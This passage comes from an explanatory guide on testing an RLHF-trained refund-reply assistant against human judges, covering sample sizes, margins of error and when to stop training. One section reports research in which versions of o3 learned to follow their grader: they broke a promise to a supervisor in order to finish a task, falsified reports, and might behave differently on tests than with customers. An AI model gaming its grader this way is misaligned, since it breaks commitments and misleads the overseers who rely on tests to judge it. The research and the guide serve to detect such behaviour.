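It should also split the results of its human comparisons by reply length. Suppose the new assistant wins 60% of 400 comparisons. It wins 65% of the 300 where its reply is longer, but only 45% of the 100 where its reply is the same length or shorter. Most of the new assistant's advantage may then come from length, and the manager has to decide whether the extra sentences help customers.

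### Models that follow their grader

A model may also learn to work out what its grader, the program or model that scores its replies, will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the behaviour the developers intend, a model that follows its grader behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend.

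Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with those preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same task. The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader and someone else, because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may assume that users want it too.

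They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and finishing the job. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
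| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, and a test about falsifying reports showed a similar change. On average across 14 tests, the models also followed the grader more on harmless questions of coding style as training went on. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

Reward-seeking is a bigger problem when the grader stands in for an aim that nobody has written down. If the aim were to state the refund date, the firm could check for the date wherever the grader was unreliable, but it has no such check for the manager's taste. An assistant that had learned her taste would score the same as one that had learned to predict the reward model, until they met a complaint that the reward model misjudges. A reward-seeking assistant might also do well on anything that looks like a test and behave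 differently with customers.

The o3 training run focused on capabilities, and the experiments used coding tasks, so the results don't show that training on human comparisons has the same effect. As an easy precaution, the firm can still make test complaints look exactly like live ones, with no mention of scoring, and include replies the assistant has actually sent.

### Testing the refund replies on people

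The firm should set up its test before training starts, so that it can keep some complaints out of the training data:

1. **Complaints:** Half are recent refund disputes. The other half are kinds that the firm has kept out of training entirely, such as a product recall or a sofa that won't fit through the door.
2. **Judges:** Most are people who supplied no training data. The reward model may have picked up the original labellers' habits, and those labellers would probably approve of them. New outsiders take the same trial as the first group, and the two managers both judge a sample of the pairs.
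3. **Questions:** Judges see the order history and two replies in random order, without knowing which assistant wrote which. They say which reply is better and whether they would send it.
4. **Repeats:** Each judge sees some pairs again a week later, as in the earlier consistency test.
5. **Reading in bulk:** The manager reads 50 new replies in a row and notes anything that keeps recurring.

### How many comparisons the test needs

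If p is the new assistant's win rate and n is the number of comparisons, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

In 95% of such tests, the measured win rate will be within this margin of the true one. With a win rate near 50% and two minutes per comparison, the margins and judging times are:

| Comparisons | Margin of error | Judging time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | 3 hours |
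| 400 | 5 points | 13 hours |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 33 hours |
| 2,400 | 2 points | 80 hours |
| 9,600 | 1 point | 320 hours |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many comparisons. For most of the firm's decisions, 400 is a sensible number. If the new assistant's true win rate is 60%, 200 comparisons give about an 80% chance of showing that it's better than the old one, but the same chance requires about 780 if the true rate is 55%.

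These figures assume that every comparison concerns a different complaint. Suppose instead that four people each judge the same 100 complaints and agree with one another 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's labellers did. Their 400 verdicts are then about as informative as 170 verdicts on different complaints, and the margin is nearly 8 points. Judges should therefore see mostly different complaints.

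Judges' random mistakes also make improvements look smaller. If judges pick the wrong reply 16% of the time, a true win rate of 65% will look like 60%. Results for small groups of complaints are even less reliable. If the 400 complaints cover eight kinds of dispute equally, the margin of error for each kind is 14 percentage points, so the firm can detect a severe problem with product recalls but not a slight weakness.

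### When to stop, collect more or retrain

With 400 comparisons between each saved version of the assistant and the starting version, invented results might look like this:

| Training steps | Average reward score | Win rate against the starting version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 200 | 1.9 | 64% |
| 300 | 2.3 | 63% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 55% |

The last version would look best on reward score alone. The versions at 200 and 300 steps are too close to tell apart, but the fall to 55% is probably real. The firm should keep the version from step 200, which has had less time to learn unwanted behaviour. The 1,600 comparisons would cost about $3,500 at the outsiders' price, so a small firm might test only two or three versions.

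Picking the version with the highest measured win rate makes that version look better than it is. If all four versions were equally good, the highest rate would be about 2.5 points too high on average. The manager should therefore test the chosen version again on the 300 fresh pairs in her budget, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points.

What the firm does next depends on what it finds:

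- **The win rate is still rising:** Keep training, and test again.
- **The win rate has levelled off:** Stop, even if the reward is still climbing.
- **The replies share a fault that someone can name:** Add a penalty for it or correct the labels that encouraged it. This is cheaper than buying comparisons.
- **Only the unseen kinds of complaint go badly:** Collect comparisons for those kinds, and have staff answer them in the meantime.
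- **The win rate has fallen and nobody can say why:** Repeat the earlier check of the reward model against the manager's choices between current replies. If its accuracy has dropped, collect new comparisons and retrain.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used small models and a simulated judge to test ways of retraining over four rounds. Training the reward model on the comparisons from every round worked far better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model was the safest choice, because policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The firm should therefore keep all its old comparisons, except any that new refund rules have made wrong, and expect to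 need another human test after every round.
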